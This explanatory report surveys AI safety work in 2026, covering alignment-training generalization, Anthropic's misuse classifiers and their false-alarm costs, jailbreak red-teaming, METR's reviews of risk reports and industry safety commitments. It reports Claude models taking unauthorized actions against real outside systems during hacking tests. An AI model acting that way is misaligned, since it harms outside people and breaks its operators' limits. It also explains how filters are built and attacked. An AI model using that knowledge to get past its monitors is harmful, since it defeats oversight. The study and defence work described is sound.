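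Other research gives mixed evidence on how well alignment training generalizes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about AI systems that behave badly or well. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and the choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and the most worrying failures may be ones that nobody has thought to test for.

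Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize much better than others. They also said that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

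Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its filters against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected outside people and organizations. Such actions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, since few users ask a model to break into a network.

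Such failures are also hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth case in records that the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

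### How a misuse filter works

Filters against misuse use the same two steps. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmless and dangerous. It has to examine both the request and the answer, because either can look harmless on its own. For example, an attacker might ask the model to replace the name of each chemical with a cooking ingredient, so that the answer reads like a recipe.

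The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, starts with a quick check of every exchange. While a language model writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The first check multiplies each by a fixed weight, which the developers set by training on examples, and adds them up:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A high score marks the exchange as suspicious. The check takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers it uses. Only suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier, which takes more computation and reads the request and the answer together. According to the United Nations University, the first check flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision weights the first check at 55% and the second classifier at 45%.

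### False alarms and running costs

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the company's filter refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic has since greatly reduced the refusals and the cost.

| | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38% more harmless requests refused | 0.05% of requests in everyday use |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more | a fortieth of the cost of a classifier that reads every exchange |

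The two cost figures have different baselines, so 23.7% can't simply be divided by 40. An earlier Anthropic test found that filtering with a smaller model added about 25% to the cost of running the main model. If a classifier that reads every exchange adds 25% to 50%, the 2026 filter adds roughly 1%.

Code checkers' false-alarm rates look far higher than Anthropic's because they are shares of all warnings, while Anthropic's are shares of all requests. Coverity's developers aimed for less than 20%, and customers ignored the tool once about 30% of its warnings were false. Google's limit is 10%. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and that the filter stops it. At a rate of 0.05%, the filter also refuses about 50 harmless requests, so 98% of its refusals are false alarms.

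Users put up with the filter because they rarely encounter it. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would get a wrong refusal about once every 13 days at the 2025 rate and once every 100 days at the 2026 rate. These are averages, and the rates vary widely among users, since a biologist will trigger a filter against biological weapons much more often than a novelist. Unlike programmers, who can switch off most checkers, users can't switch off the filter, though they can move to a competitor.

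The 2025 filter's overhead was high compared with that of popular code checkers. NullAway lengthened builds by 15%, and Google's hardened C++ library slowed programs by only 0.3%. The filter runs every time someone uses the product, as do the run-time tests in sound gradual typing. In both cases, engineers sharply reduced the overhead by identifying checks they could skip.

### What the filters miss

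Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its first filters, and they found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight dangerous questions past the 2026 filter. No single method produced answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This definition of a successful attack is demanding, because a method that worked on seven questions would not have counted.

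Anthropic has also automated the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of building a system that could find at least as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October, three months early. Attackers can presumably build such systems too.

A filter can also have a gap that its owner doesn't know about. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Users can complain at once when a filter wrongly refuses a request, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

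### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires it to explain regularly why it considers the risk from its models acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of models pursuing harmful goals as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. It breaks this risk into a series of claims. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe character faults that appear in most situations but that Anthropic has missed. If they did have such faults, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

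METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in October 2026 that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to their training or Anthropic's safeguards. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's private version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

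So the conclusion may have been true even though the argument for it was weak. Similarly, Clousot's assumptions were often false without hiding any errors that the researchers could find. But a guarantee that rests on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve as quickly, whereas Clousot's assumptions don't become more dangerous over time.

METR's other reviews followed a similar pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also based its agreement partly on what the models could not do. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of AI taking over research and development, but found the evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low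 in July, and added that the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### The end of the promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that in effect promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, the company now promises to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks.

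Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe". Supporters also backed the change because the next level of the old policy seemed to require protecting models from theft by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach that level within two years, and supporters saw no way to have such protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

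They also argued that evidence about risk is seldom clear enough to trigger a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model posed little danger of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A promise to stop whenever safety is unproven can produce false alarms, as a sound type checker can. In this case, a false alarm would mean a long halt for a safe model while competitors kept going.

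Critics argue that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company's business. They say outsiders can't rely on a promise the company can rewrite at that point, and that a vaguer policy makes it easier for managers to convince themselves that whatever suits the business is acceptable. The old policy already had this weakness, since Anthropic had always openly reserved the right to revise it, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments.

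The old promise affected Anthropic's work while it lasted. The company's researchers prioritized the misuse filters largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks, and many departments had to cooperate to put the filters into its products. The policy may also have distorted priorities. Security staff concentrated on a few measures against model theft, possibly at the expense of many smaller, duller improvements.

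### Delays without a promise

Anthropic interrupted its work twice in the months after it dropped the promise. In summer 2026, after the incidents in which Claude acted against real systems, it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that only one other leading AI company, OpenAI, had disclosed such a pause before. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

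In November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the general release of its most capable new models until its misuse filters improve.

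The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the steps but thought them far too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), they estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. During the delay, Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and other companies continue their work.

The delays show that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to resume, so outsiders can learn little from the delays about what it would do under greater pressure from competitors.

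### The Paris Call and the EU code

Companies can also make the same commitment together, so that none falls behind by making it alone. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

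The safety chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four main dangers before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. They send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

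| | Paris Call | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | France, Canada and four other countries; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies | about two dozen companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
| Not signed by | the United States, China, Google, Meta | Meta |
| Outside testing | "where appropriate" | expected for the most capable models, with exceptions |
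| Reports of serious incidents | no deadline | first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Limits on risk | none in common | each company sets its own and must justify them |

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Following the code is a recognized way for signatories to show that they obey the law. Meta, which did not sign, has to show it by other means. The Act also gives the Commission enforcement powers that have no equivalent in the Paris Call. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

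Neither document defines how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU code, a company could set a high risk limit and stay within it, just as a program can meet a weak specification, although the AI Office can object. Counting signatures also understates the importance of Google and Meta's absence from the Paris Call, because a few companies may account for most of the risk.

### Have loose commitments tightened?

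Publishing safety plans has moved from voluntary toward mandatory, much as Dart and TypeScript became stricter once most of their users had accepted the stricter rules. Anthropic published its policy voluntarily in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2025, the EU code set out what such a framework should contain, and a California law, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

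Outside review has also become stricter, at least at Anthropic. For the October 2026 review, METR's staff saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. For the November review, METR had extensive access to other private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei reports that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

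In Seoul, the sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. This promise has not become stricter in the same way. SB 53 did not turn it into a common limit, and Anthropic has dropped its own version. A company loses little by publishing a plan, but it could fall behind its competitors if it stops, and no one controls all AI developers as Google controls Dart.

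Amodei wants legislation to fill part of this gap. His outline includes outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, though he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and colleagues doubt that rules in one country would be enough. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore probably require an international agreement.
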